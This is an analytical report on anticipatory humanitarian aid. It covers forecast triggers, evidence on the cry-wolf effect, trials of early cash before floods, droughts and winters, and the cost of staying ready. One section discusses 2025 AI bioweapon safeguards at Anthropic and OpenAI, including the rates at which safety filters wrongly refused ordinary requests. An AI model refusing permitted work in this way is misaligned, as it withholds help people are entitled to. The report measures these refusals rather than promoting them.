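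Eloise shows that the actions were low-regret, because the kits and the training kept their value. It doesn't show that the decision was right, because nobody in December was acting on a forecast of Eloise. A better defence of the decision is that the 3 km/h gap was probably smaller than the error in a three-day wind forecast. Still, the team overrode a written threshold, and a group with that much discretion could also decide not to act when a forecast is just above the threshold. The Red Cross later revised the plan, mainly because the supply chain had struggled to deliver so much within 72 hours.

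### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Many forecasters fear a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms teach people to ignore warnings. The best-known evidence for this effect comes from the US, where about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. After controlling for factors including the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

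That is a large effect on casualties, the outcome that matters most. But the analysis did not observe whether people ignored the warnings, so some unmeasured difference between the areas could explain part of the effect.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four online surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and matched their answers with each county's record of warnings and false alarms over the previous five years. Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Surprisingly, those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

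These surveys have weaknesses too. People may misremember what they did or make it sound better than it was. The false alarm ratio was also high nearly everywhere, averaging about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. A study that mostly compares high false alarm ratios with even higher ones could miss an effect that exists across the whole country.

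Other surveys don't settle the matter. Lim and colleagues describe a survey of 804 people in which a county's actual false alarm ratio did predict what people did, but not what they thought the ratio was. If both findings are right, the effect can't come simply from residents keeping count of false alarms.

An experiment can better isolate the effect of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students manage road salting over 60 simulated winter nights, 18 of them freezing. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting paid off on average when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer advised the students, and the researchers varied the chance of freezing at which it recommended salting.

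| Computer advises salt at | Times it advised salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

Students in an experiment trusted advice to salt roads less, and followed it less often, when the false alarm ratio was 68% than when it was 64%. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers as calling this the first significant cry wolf effect in a controlled experiment on weather decisions, though a moderate one. Part of the effect may have been good sense, because the extra advice at the higher ratio came on nights when salting wasn't worth the money.

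Raising the threshold to bring false alarms below 64% meant missing many more freezing nights, but it did not significantly increase compliance and brought little or no gain in trust. Telling people the probability of frost along with the advice was more useful. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, explaining the cost-loss calculation, or the long-run benefit of following the advice, improved neither trust nor decisions. This suggests that agencies may not preserve trust by explaining that acting on warnings is worthwhile in the long run despite false alarms.

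Even a modest loss of trust can change the best threshold. Suppose each false alarm leads 10% of people to ignore the next real warning. If that warning could have prevented a loss of 4, the false alarm does up to 0.4 of further harm, which could raise the threshold from 25% to about 32%. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulate this process for floods over 1,000 years. In their model, trust matters most where floods are rare, because people forget past floods and forecasters have few chances to win back trust. But the model assumes that false alarms reduce trust, so it isn't evidence that they do.

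It's also unclear how far the tornado studies apply to relief. Someone who shelters from a tornado that never comes loses time and perhaps sleep, but a family that receives cash before a flood that never comes is better off. Donors are the most likely to lose patience, and none of these experiments tested them.

### Precautions at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

Two AI companies took precautions in 2025 without showing that a model had crossed the relevant threshold. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which its policy required for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological, chemical or similar weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could do this, but had not determined that it could. On 17 July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out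 tasks, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic added filters that check conversations for a narrow range of dangerous weapons information, and tightened the security around the model's weights. OpenAI trained its model to refuse dangerous requests and added automatic monitoring for biological threats. Neither company delayed its product to look for better evidence.

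In tests that Anthropic published in early 2025, an earlier version of the filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about one in 260, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 24%. Biologists probably face more refusals than this average suggests, because their legitimate questions are the most likely to resemble dangerous ones. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a new design that wrongly refused about one request in 2,000 and needed only about 1% more computing. The burden of the security work and of OpenAI's safeguards is harder to estimate.

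Evidence on the danger is mixed. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic asked small groups to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The research group Active Site then ran a larger trial in a laboratory between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with the internet alone.

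The laboratory result suggests that novices could do less in practice than good written plans had implied. So few people in either group succeeded that the result doesn't show the precautions were false alarms. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. Because the trial studied novices, it also can't show how much the models would help someone with more training.

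Neither company has much to regret in the second sense. Each had evidence that the ability might be close, and a filter is easy to remove, while nobody can recall stolen weights or dangerous advice. The filters were low-regret from the start for most users, but less so for Anthropic, because 24% more computing is a substantial expense for a company that sells access to its models. Anthropic could still use what it learned to build the cheaper version. Both companies also kept such safeguards on the more capable models they released later that year.

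The two cases are limited evidence of the companies' willingness to act on a warning, because the precaution was only a modest burden. Each company could take it and release its product on the same day. If a company repeats the precaution by treating every new model as High because it can't rule the ability out, the rating no longer helps outsiders tell which models are the most dangerous, even if the safeguards remain worth having.

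## Did cash sent before floods do better than cash sent afterwards?

Cash sent before floods probably does better, but the advantage looks modest. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) found that households in Nepal and Bangladesh that received cash within days of a flood's peak ate better and felt better than households still waiting for the same sum. Once the second group received its cash, the two groups fared about equally.

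Studies of early aid make two comparisons that people often confuse. Comparing early cash with no cash shows whether money helps people through a flood. A study has to compare early cash with the same amount sent later to show whether timing matters.

The difference affects where an agency should set its trigger. In the earlier cost-loss example, acting early cost 1 and prevented a loss of 4, so the threshold was 25%. That assumed the alternative was to do nothing, but agencies usually send help eventually. Suppose cash sent after the flood also costs 1 and prevents a loss of 3. Acting early then gains 4*p* − 1 on average, where *p* is the probability of a flood. Waiting gains 2*p*, because the agency pays only if the flood comes. Acting early is better only when *p* is above 50%. In general, the threshold is

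*C* / (*C* + *G*),

where *C* is the cost of the payment and *G* is the extra loss that early cash prevents compared with later cash. A study of early cash against no cash can't provide *G*.

### The Jamuna in 2020: early cash against no cash

After the Jamuna trigger fired in July 2020, the World Food Programme (WFP) sent 4,500 taka (about $53) to each of 23,434 households, enough to buy roughly two weeks of food. More than half of the households received the money on 14 July, and on average it came seven days before the water peaked in their area.

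WFP targeted 40,000 households and reached 38,000 by phone, but it had time to hire only one of Bangladesh's 16 mobile-money companies, bKash. Families without a working bKash account received nothing. Pople and colleagues used these families as a comparison group, as they were on the same lists and lived in the same villages as the recipients. In the survey, 97% of respondents had access to some kind of mobile wallet, so many families missed out only because they used another company or their account had lapsed.

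Ten to 12 weeks after the payments, interviewers phoned 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had left out. The table's right-hand column shows the comparison group's average plus the estimated effect of the cash.

| | Left out | Selected for cash |
|---|---|---|
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
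| Evacuated family members | 30% | 33% |
| Evacuated livestock | 17% | 21% |
| Bought food before the flood | 38% | 42% |
| Lost goats, sheep or pigs | 31% | 28% |

The households selected for cash also lost less overall, on an index that combines dead livestock, damaged belongings and ruined crops. The largest effect was on hunger during the flood. In a smaller survey that December, 29% of the households not selected recalled at least one day when an adult ate nothing, compared with an estimated 11% or so of those selected.

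By December, the other families had caught up on children's meals and life satisfaction, but adults in the households selected for cash had clearly better diets. This is odd because the first survey had found no clear difference in adults' diets. The December survey covered only 1,537 households and excluded the areas that WFP had chosen for a later round of cash, so this late improvement needs confirming.

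### Why the Jamuna study is not a randomised trial

The families on the Jamuna who received cash were not chosen at random. Families that keep a bKash account active may be better organised or better connected than others, and might have coped better with the flood anyway. The recipients were slightly better educated than the other families. Pople and colleagues had no survey from before the flood and no data on income or wealth, so they couldn't check for other differences.

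The researchers tested two of the most likely problems. Some households might have reactivated a lapsed account in time for the later payments, but the results were almost the same for those paid on 14 July, who had no time to reactivate one. Among people with no schooling, the effects on welfare were also similar, but the effects on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant.

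Two other problems would bias the estimate in opposite directions. Families left out could see their neighbours receiving money, which may have made them less satisfied and so exaggerated the effect of the cash. But 12% of them reported receiving a WFP payment, which would make the effect look smaller.

The estimates have also changed between versions of the study. Life satisfaction was 12.5% higher among recipients in the 2021 version, which Anticipation Hub's *Evidence database* summarises, and 18.7% higher in the 2026 article. Recipients were no more likely to prepare for the flood in the earlier version, but took 9% more precautions in the later one. Both versions report benefits for children's meals, evacuation and assets, so the finding that recipients benefited is more reliable than any single percentage.

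The same database describes a smaller study of the 2020 floods. The Bangladesh Red Crescent had sent the same sum to 3,789 households a day or two before an earlier peak. Researchers compared 222 recipients with 222 other households and found that 27% of recipients evacuated someone, against 11% of the others. That gap of 16 percentage points is about five times the gap in the larger study. This study was not randomised either, and its figure deserves less weight because the sample was so small.

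The Jamuna study mostly tests cash against no cash, and Pople and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't compare early cash with cash sent after the flood. Their case for acting early is indirect. Recipients bought food and moved animals before the water peaked, and a payment months later would have come too late to help with that. The first survey also took place at about the time ordinary relief would have arrived, so the families who received no cash show what people go through while they wait for it.

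Some of the benefit may have come from information, though. Only 60% of the families left out said they had received a flood warning, and an unexpected payment from WFP may itself have warned people. If so, a text message could have provided part of the benefit for much less money.

Pople and colleagues also looked for an effect of timing among the recipients. The flood peaked on different dates in different places, so the payment of 14 July gave some families more time before the peak than others. Each extra day seemed to improve children's meals and life satisfaction slightly, but neither effect remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes.

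### Nepal and Bangladesh: the same cash, weeks apart

To test the effect of timing, Christian and colleagues randomly assigned whole villages to receive WFP cash either around the time of the flood or some weeks later. Both groups received a flood warning and the same sum, so the warning can't explain a difference between them.

| | Nepal, 2022 | Bangladesh, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Villages | 138 | 300 |
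| Payment per household | 15,000 rupees ($115) | 5,000 taka ($41) |
| Share of a month's minimum food costs | 80% | 39% |
| Flood peak | 9 October | 6 July |
| Early payment | From 11 October | From 4 July |
| Later payment | Late November | Early August |
| Payment to a third group | – | 6 September |
| Surveys | Early November, mid-January, late May | July, mid-August, September |

The later group received its money after the first survey and before the other two. The next table combines results from the two countries and shows the early group's result minus the later group's. The food consumption score runs from 0 to 112 and measures how often a household eats different types of food, giving more weight to nutritious ones. The other two measures are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much households differ from one another.

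| Early group minus later group | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had received cash | Early group only | Both groups | Both groups |
| Food consumption score | +1.1 (2.4%) | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Life satisfaction | +0.179 | +0.007 | +0.020 |
| Symptoms of anxiety and depression | −0.101 | +0.005 | −0.004 |

The first survey therefore also compares cash with no cash, this time with random assignment. Early recipients were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet, mostly because they ate more meat. They also relied less on measures such as skipping meals. In Bangladesh, where the researchers asked about money, early recipients had borrowed $9 less and saved $3 more than the later group.

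The gain in the food consumption score is less certain than the gain in life satisfaction. If early cash had no effect, a difference of that size would appear by chance about 6% of the time, and the gain isn't statistically significant in Bangladesh alone.

None of the differences the table shows for the second and third surveys is statistically significant. The one clear exception among the main outcomes, which the table omits, is that early recipients in Bangladesh still relied slightly less on skipping meals and similar measures in September.

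### Is early cash better, or only earlier?

A sceptic could argue that early cash only moves the benefit from August to July, without increasing the total. Later cash might do more good, because needs can grow as a crisis goes on and a flood can close markets or push up prices. But a family that receives money early can save some of it for later, while a family still waiting can spend early only if somebody will lend to it.

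The later group caught up with the early group once its own money arrived, but did not overtake it. It should have overtaken the early group if early cash only moved the benefit forward. Christian and colleagues conclude that total welfare rose, because the early group was better off at first and no worse off later.

A lack of significant differences doesn't prove that the groups were equal, but the estimates are precise enough to support this argument. In the second survey, the 95% confidence interval for life satisfaction runs from about −0.07 to +0.08 standard deviations. At the lower end, the later group would be ahead by 0.07, far less than the 0.179 by which it had trailed. At the same end of the interval for the food consumption score, it would be ahead by about 0.4 points, after trailing by 1.1.

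The third group in Bangladesh had still received nothing in mid-August, six weeks after the early payment and about two weeks after the later one. The early group's food consumption score was then 2.2 points higher than the third group's, so the early cash was still helping. The later group's score was 1.1 points higher, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Life satisfaction, by contrast, was about the same in all three groups by mid-August, including the one that had received nothing. The later payment therefore does not explain why that group caught up. Distress had eased even without cash, and the early payment had helped while distress was at its worst. This is a good argument for paying quickly, because a payment in August came too late to relieve the distress people felt in July.

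The evidence from Nepal is weaker on this point. The second survey there took place about six weeks after the later payment, so it could have missed a benefit that lasted only a month. The study also had no third group to show whether the early cash was still helping.

A bigger problem is that the early payments in Nepal began after the river had peaked. The trigger was met on 8 October, the peak came the next day, and the first payments went out on 11 October. About 46% of the early group had their money three days after the peak, and more than 90% had it within two weeks. The trial in Nepal therefore compared fast relief with slower relief. Nepal also had the clearer gain in the food consumption score, 2.9 points against 0.5 in Bangladesh, although its payment was nearly three times as large in dollars.

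The trial is therefore stronger evidence for sending cash quickly than for sending it before the peak. A forecast trigger is one way to send cash quickly, because work starts before anyone can see the damage. But an agency with a list of recipients, money set aside and a rule based on the actual water level might be nearly as fast, and it would have fewer false alarms. None of these studies compares cash sent a few days before the peak with cash sent a few days after it.

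Acting early may help more in ordinary relief work than it did in the trial. The later group waited a month for cash in Bangladesh and six weeks in Nepal, while WFP's cash often takes two or three months to arrive after a flood. Early recipients did slightly better over the trial's few weeks, and a longer wait would give them more time to benefit. The researchers found no lasting change in income, assets or farming.

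### Northeast Nigeria: a larger sum, three months apart

An earlier trial in Nigeria gave families much more money and found different benefits. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, ran it with the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI). *Anticipatory cash transfer for climate resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers randomly divided 1,450 households in six flood-prone communities in Adamawa state into two equal groups. One group received 195,000 naira (about $400) in late July 2022, and the other received the same sum on 7 November, after the flood. Both groups received early warning messages.

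The trial had no group without cash. The families were already eligible for help after a flood, and the International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023) explains that withholding it would have been unethical. The gap between the payments was also longer than the researchers had intended. The committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners* reports that the second payment came about two months late because the flood season was long and the communities were hard to reach.

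The early payment didn't come before all the flooding either. By the day of the first payments, flash floods had already cut three of the six communities off from the main road and made them reachable only by boat. The river then fell during an unexpectedly long dry spell in August before rising again. Someone judging the trigger mid-month might have called it a false alarm.

Households that received cash early took more precautions, such as harvesting early, storing food or moving the family. They took about 0.17 more each, compared with an average of about two. In the early group, 57% invested in productive assets such as tools and livestock, compared with 44% of the later group. But the later group had held its money for only a month by the December survey, so part of that gap may have closed afterwards.

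The researchers found no significant difference in food consumption or life satisfaction. This fits the results from Nepal and Bangladesh, because the only follow-up survey took place after both groups had received their cash. Nobody measured how people ate between August and October, when only one group had received cash. By December, 94% of households in each group had an acceptable diet, which left little room for a difference between them.

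Balana and colleagues also suggest other explanations. Many families eat what they grow, and early recipients may have lent food or money to neighbours in the later group. This sharing would narrow the gap between the groups. It was more likely in Nigeria than in Nepal or Bangladesh because the Nigerian trial divided households within the same community. The IRC suggests that the payment was large enough for early recipients to invest some of it and still have money for food after the flood.

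The trial's best-known result is that early cash reduced harmful coping strategies, which help people get by but leave them worse off later. The IRC reports that early recipients were less likely to cut meals, borrow for food or sell livestock. An abstract of the working paper from IFPRI also describes the reduction as significant.

The version of the paper by Balana and colleagues does not include that result among its findings, and its raw figures slightly favour the later group. In December, 59% of the early group fell into the best category on an index of food-related coping, compared with 64% of the later group. A statistical adjustment might reverse so small a gap, and the later group had the advantage of having received its cash more recently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the evidence for better preparation and more investment is stronger than the evidence on coping.

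### Choosing recipients before or after the flood

An agency that acts on a forecast will pay some families who stay dry and miss others who are flooded. If it waits, it can see which places flooded and send the money there. None of the three studies measures this advantage of waiting. In both randomised trials, the researchers chose the early and late recipients before the flood, so neither group was better targeted. Christian and colleagues say that their results leave out any difference in targeting.

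A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that later cash does good worth 1 for a flooded household, early cash does good worth 1 + *g*, and cash at either time does good worth *b* for a household that stays dry. Let *q*ₑ be the share of early recipients who are flooded and *q*ₗ the share of later recipients who were. For the same number of payments, early cash does more good in total if

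*g* > (*q*ₗ − *q*ₑ)(1 − *b*) / *q*ₑ.

If 60% of early recipients and 90% of later recipients are flooded, and cash does half as much good for a dry household as later cash does for a flooded one, early cash has to do at least 25% more good per flooded household to match later cash overall.

On the Jamuna in 2020, poor targeting was probably a minor problem. Among families who were on the same lists as the recipients but were left out, 87% reported water at or above floor level. Even if later aid had gone only to flooded homes, early cash would have needed to do only 7% more good per flooded household to match it. In the 2024 trial in Bangladesh, water entered only 39% of homes, so by the same calculation early cash would have needed to do 78% more good. But 88% of households in the trial said the flood had harmed someone's health, and if they all count as affected, the requirement falls to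 about 7%. The case for early cash therefore depends heavily on whom the agency means to help, and the agency has to decide that before it can measure its targeting errors.

All three studies also took place in years when serious flooding followed the trigger, so they can't show the average result over many alarms, some of them false. Pople and colleagues argue that this matters little on the Jamuna, because they consider the forecasts there very accurate and the money would go to poor families even if no flood came. They accept that early cash becomes less worthwhile as forecasts get worse, and that nobody yet knows how accurate a forecast has to be to justify it.

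A more complete trial would randomly assign districts instead of households. In some districts, the agency would pay people when a forecast showed they were at risk. In the others, it would wait for the flood and then pay people whose homes had been flooded, as quickly as it could. The trial would have to cover several alarms, including false ones, and count the money the agency saved by waiting when no flood came.

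## What do drought and winter programmes show, and what does readiness cost?

Droughts and hard winters do their damage over months, so agencies have longer to act than before a flood. In the trials so far, early cash eased hunger sooner and sometimes helped herders keep their animals, but lasting gains were rare. Few studies count what agencies spend to stay ready in years when no disaster comes, and that spending can cancel out the advantage of acting early.

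### Niger: cash before the hungry months

In Niger, a drought in one year causes hunger in the next. Families harvest between September and November, and by the following June many have run out of grain. The months until the next harvest are the lean season, when food prices rise and agencies usually hand out cash.

After the poor rains of 2021, a government programme sent emergency payments to 15,300 drought-affected households in 2021/22, according to the World Bank. The trigger, described in the Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash*, was met when a satellite-based index of the water available to crops fell 10% below its median. The programme paid some families early, between March and June, and tested these payments against the usual ones between July and September.

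Such a trigger fires after the rains have failed, so nobody has to predict the weather. It can still be wrong if hunger doesn't follow. Flood planners can rarely wait this long because a flood does its harm so soon after the rain.

*The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) compared large payments before the lean season, the traditional payments during it, and smaller payments throughout the year. The trial's registration, *What is the value of early response?* (Bossuroy and colleagues, 2022), covers the wider Sahel region. It sets the same total payment per household in every group, equal to 10–15% of what a household consumes in a year, and a planned sample of 4,000–4,500 households in 160–180 villages. A trial of that size should detect a 12% rise in daily food consumption but could miss a smaller one.

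Slides by Pople, Premand and colleagues, *Le plus tôt, le mieux?*, divide the results by season. Before the lean season, families who had been paid early ate better than those still waiting. The waiting families were paid during the lean season and then ate better than the early group. The early group's gain tended to be larger, so early payment was better overall for both food and psychological well-being. The groups no longer differed after the lean season or nine months later. Early recipients saved more and changed when they borrowed, but the researchers found no effect on livelihoods.

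This result is less favourable to early payment than the one from the flood trials, where families who were paid later caught up with those paid early but did not overtake them. In Niger they did overtake them for a while, so early cash partly shifted the benefit to an earlier date. Whether paying early was better overall depends on whether the gain in April outweighs the loss in August.

*Findings from a cluster randomised trial of unconditional cash transfers in Niger* (Sibson, Grijalva‐Eternod and colleagues, 2018) reports an older trial on children's health, which followed 2,073 poor households in 39 villages through 2015. Each household received £144 in total, either in four payments from June or in six from April. Households paid from April had better access to food in April and May, but the groups were level by the end of the year.

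The earlier start did not reduce acute malnutrition among children. The odds of acute malnutrition were 1.09 times as high in the early group (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.55), so a moderate benefit or a moderate harm remains possible. Fever and malaria had increased in both groups, and cash may do little against those. The early group also received about a third less each month, so the trial tested smaller monthly payments as well as earlier ones.

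### Mongolia: money for herders before the worst of winter

In Mongolia, a very cold and snowy winter after a dry summer can kill millions of livestock. The winter of 2009/10 killed about 10 million animals, or 23% of the national total. The country's weather institute publishes risk maps from November, and aid agencies use them as triggers.

Kraehnert, Mogge and Roeckert (2024), in *Anticipatory humanitarian cash transfers in the context of weather disasters*, registered a trial with 925 herding households in 111 sub-districts. They randomly chose 50 of the sub-districts for payment, and in March 2021 the aid organisation People in Need sent 381 households there an average of $236, about the price of four sheep. Households in the other sub-districts received nothing. The final survey covered 815 households.

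*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in the Context of Weather Disasters* (Mogge, Roeckert and Kraehnert, 2025) found that the cash had no significant effect across the whole sample. Among households with smaller herds, it increased herd size, investment in the herd and how much of their own livestock they ate. The researchers measured these effects an average of seven months after the winter and describe them as large. *Charity hazard in climate adaptation* (Roeckert, Mogge and colleagues, 2026) puts the cutoff between smaller and larger herds at 300 animals.

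The price of four sheep plausibly matters more to a poorer herder, but a researcher who divides a sample in enough ways will eventually find a group that seems to have benefited. The team registered the trial in January 2024, after data collection ended in 2022, and the registered design doesn't mention a split by herd size. So we can't tell from the public record whether the researchers chose the split before they saw the results.

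It is also unclear how the money helped. RWI's *From forecasts to action*, a summary from the researchers' institute, reports that extreme conditions reached only a third of the study region. Mogge and colleagues found no difference in the cash's effect by severity, although it should have helped most in the hardest-hit areas if it worked by getting animals through the winter. The sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. Or the $236 may have helped poor herders as it would have in any year, in which case the result would support giving them cash but would be a weak argument for basing the payments on forecasts.

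An earlier Mongolian study by Gros and colleagues looked at cash combined with veterinary kits. Humphrey and Kurtz (2026) report in *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, a review from the aid organisation Mercy Corps, that fewer animals died and more of their young survived. Every recipient got both cash and a kit, so the study can't separate their effects. Neither Mongolian study compared early aid with the same aid sent later, and RWI lists that comparison among the research still needed.

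The Mongolian record also lets us follow a trigger over several years, which is rarely possible. Roeckert and colleagues list the winters in which agencies sent early aid and the winters in which a disaster occurred. For the seven winters from 2017/18 to 2023/24, the two lists combine as follows.

| | Winter disaster | No winter disaster listed |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies sent early aid | 5 | 1 (2018/19) |
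| Agencies did not | 0 | 1 (2021/22) |

Only one alarm in six was false, but these are national counts, and a disaster in a few provinces is enough for the whole winter to count as a hit. In November 2020, the map showed 85% of the country at risk. Every household in the survey lived in an area with at least medium risk, but two-thirds of the region escaped extreme conditions, so the alarm that winter was probably false for a typical herder there.

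Early aid could also do harm if herders came to rely on it and stopped buying livestock insurance. Roeckert and colleagues found no sign of this, but their results do not rule out a fall of up to 2 percentage points in the share of herders buying insurance. That would matter in a region where 7% to 20% of herders buy it in a given year.

### Somalia: one payment or three

Ahead of a forecast drought in Somalia, researchers in a trial by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) randomly assigned households to receive either $210 at once or $70 a month for three months. Humphrey and Kurtz report that both methods improved food security and household finances, but only the lump sum significantly reduced livestock losses.

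This is probably because saving a herd takes a lot of money at once. A family may have to stockpile fodder, pay a vet or move its animals, and $70 may not cover any of these. Mercy Corps found a similar pattern in a trial in Iraq, though the trial did not involve anticipatory action. People who received a lump sum were more likely to repair their homes or buy productive assets, while smaller repeated payments did more to steady everyday spending.

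But a significant effect in one group and no significant effect in the other doesn't prove that the two effects differ. Suppose the lump sum saved 2 animals per household and the instalments saved 1.2, each with a margin of error of 1.6. Only the lump sum's effect would be significant, but the gap of 0.8 could easily be due to chance. Humphrey and Kurtz don't give the size of either effect, so it's unclear whether this happened in Somalia.

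### When does early aid protect a livelihood?

Humphrey and Kurtz use these studies and the flood trials to explain why results vary. They conclude that early aid is most likely to protect livelihoods when the disaster threatens severe losses, the payment is large enough to prevent them, and families can take clear action in time. In other cases, early aid mostly brings forward benefits that later aid would also provide.

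| Programme | Expected losses | Payment | Clear protective action? | Effect on livelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods, Nepal and Bangladesh | Moderate | $115 and $41 | Few | No lasting effect |
| Floods, Nigeria | Severe | $400 | Yes, such as reinforcing homes | More preparation and investment |
| Winter, Mongolia | Severe | $236 | Yes, protecting the herd | Larger herds, for poorer herders only |
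| Drought, Somalia | Severe | $210 at once | Disputed | Fewer animals lost |
| Drought, Niger | Severe | 10–15% of yearly consumption | Unclear | None found |

Humphrey and Kurtz drew their conditions from the same studies that are in the table, so the account was bound to fit it well. Nigeria differs from Bangladesh in the size of the threat, the size of the payment and the actions families could take, so comparing the two can't show which of these mattered. Humphrey and Kurtz acknowledge that the evaluations were not designed to test the effect of severity.

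The Mongolian trial comes closest to such a test, and its cash did not help herders more where the winter was worse. The severity condition therefore lacks direct support. The result does not clearly refute it, because herders act on the forecast, which was bad across the whole region.

The condition about clear actions has a different problem, which is that it can only explain results afterwards unless planners can tell beforehand whether a clear action exists. Humphrey and Kurtz use it to explain why early cash in Niger did nothing for livelihoods. They argue that Somali herders in the 2021 drought had no clear option either, because selling animals early would lock in a loss if the rains improved, and moving the herd could take a family into a conflict. Yet in the FAO trial, Somali herders who received a lump sum lost fewer animals in a drought, so they evidently found something useful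 to do.

Humphrey and Kurtz also go too far in claiming that the Mongolian cash protected herds in ways that aid after the shock could not replicate. The comparison group received no cash at all, so the study did not test later aid. The claim may be true, since later aid cannot save animals that have already died, but a payment in May might have let families rebuild their herds by the time of the survey.

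Their practical advice doesn't depend on the whole theory. If a programme is meant to save livestock, its planners should base the payment on the cost of fodder and a vet rather than on a month's food budget.

### Turkana: $112,000 and no payments

IRC, which ran the Nigerian trial, also ran the programme in Turkana, Kenya, where the trigger never fired. Over six months, eight people assessed needs, registered 1,300 households and watched government forecasts. Labeille and Kirby put the cost at roughly $112,000 and ask whether it was a waste or a reasonable price for being able to act.

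It is easy to argue that the programme was a waste, because it spent about $86 per household and delivered nothing. Its total spending would have funded about 2,100 of the $53 payments that the World Food Programme made to families on the Jamuna in 2020, before delivery costs. Turkana is also poor enough that cash would have been useful there even without a drought or flood.

Spending on readiness can be seen as an insurance premium, which people don't regret paying just because their house never burns down. IRC could not have registered 1,300 households in the few days after a flood warning. Its spending gave it the ability to pay them in time, whether or not the trigger fired. An AI developer could defend spending on safeguards for a capability its models turn out not to have in the same way.

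But readiness, like insurance, can cost too much, and a quiet season doesn't show whether it did. Suppose each season has a one-in-five chance that the trigger fires and a disaster follows. An agency that pays $86 per household for a single season of readiness breaks even only if early cash does $430 more good per household than later help would, which is more than the entire payment in Nigeria. If the same preparation lasted five seasons at no further cost, $86 of extra benefit per household would be enough.

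So a lot depends on how much of the work IRC can reuse. Household lists go out of date as families move, and someone has to keep watching the forecasts. But an agency would have spent part of the $112,000 on registration after a disaster anyway.

Agencies also have some control over the cost. Labeille and Kirby point out that a lean programme can spend little until a long-range forecast suggests trouble, while others maintain permanent systems. The lean approach uses a readiness trigger like the one on the Jamuna. It saves money in quiet years but leaves less time to prepare.

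### What the published ratios count

Early action can also cost more in a year when the disaster does come. IRC's *Livelihoods Cost-Effectiveness Brief* (2023) reports that in the Nigerian flood programme, early cash cost $695 per household and later cash $598. Each family received about $400 either way, so the remaining costs were roughly $295 and $198. Early cash would have had to do 16% more good per household to be as cost-effective as later cash.

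Labeille and Kirby cite a Start Network review that found early action can be cheaper, because supplies cost less to buy and move before a shock. The two findings are compatible because the agency keeps the saving when it buys the supplies itself, but when it sends cash, the family benefits from the lower prices and the agency's costs don't fall.

A benefit-cost ratio divides the value of the losses prevented by the cost of the aid. FAO has reported ratios of 1.36 to 2.98 for early action in Central America, well below the figure of up to 7 quoted for countries such as Kenya and Nepal. A ratio above 1 means a programme pays for itself only if the calculation includes false alarms.

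If a benefit-cost ratio covers only alarms that a disaster followed, the cost-loss rule implies that the programme breaks even when the share of correct alarms equals 1 divided by the ratio. A ratio of 7 requires 14% of alarms to be correct, and 2.98 requires 34%, but 1.36 requires 74%, which few triggers are likely to achieve. These percentages exclude standing costs and assume that false alarms bring no benefit.

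The largest estimates of savings come from models. *The Economics of Early Response and Resilience Series*, published by the UK government, combined simulations of how droughts affect household economies with national data on the cost of aid. It estimated that early response in Kenya would save $21 billion over 20 years, and it called economic concerns about "false early response" unwarranted. Savings that large would easily cover the cost of a few false alarms. But the estimate depends on families faring much better in a drought when aid comes early, and in the Niger trial the differences between people who received early aid and those who received it later had disappeared soon after the lean season.

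Even a careful cost study can make a programme look too good if it counts only the outcomes that improved. IRC (2025) compared community-led early action, at $81,946 per community, with early cash for households, at $71,720. It divided the extra cost by the improvement in 6 of 30 measures of resilience, arrived at $10,000–18,000 per outcome, and judged the community-led approach cost-effective. With 30 measures, one or two would typically appear to change by chance. Six is more than that, but the ratio leaves out the other 24 measures, which the extra money may not have changed.

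### The years that nobody evaluates

Most impact evaluations cover cases where a real disaster followed the alarm, because researchers can only measure how cash helps people through a flood when there is both cash and a flood. The World Food Programme alone produced 24 pieces of evidence from 12 countries between 2021 and 2024, and its synthesis covers 16 of those pieces, according to Anticipation Hub's *WFP’s updated evidence base on anticipatory action 2025*. The synthesis examines the effect of help given before shocks, so it provides little evidence about shocks that no alarm preceded, or about seasons like the one in Turkana.

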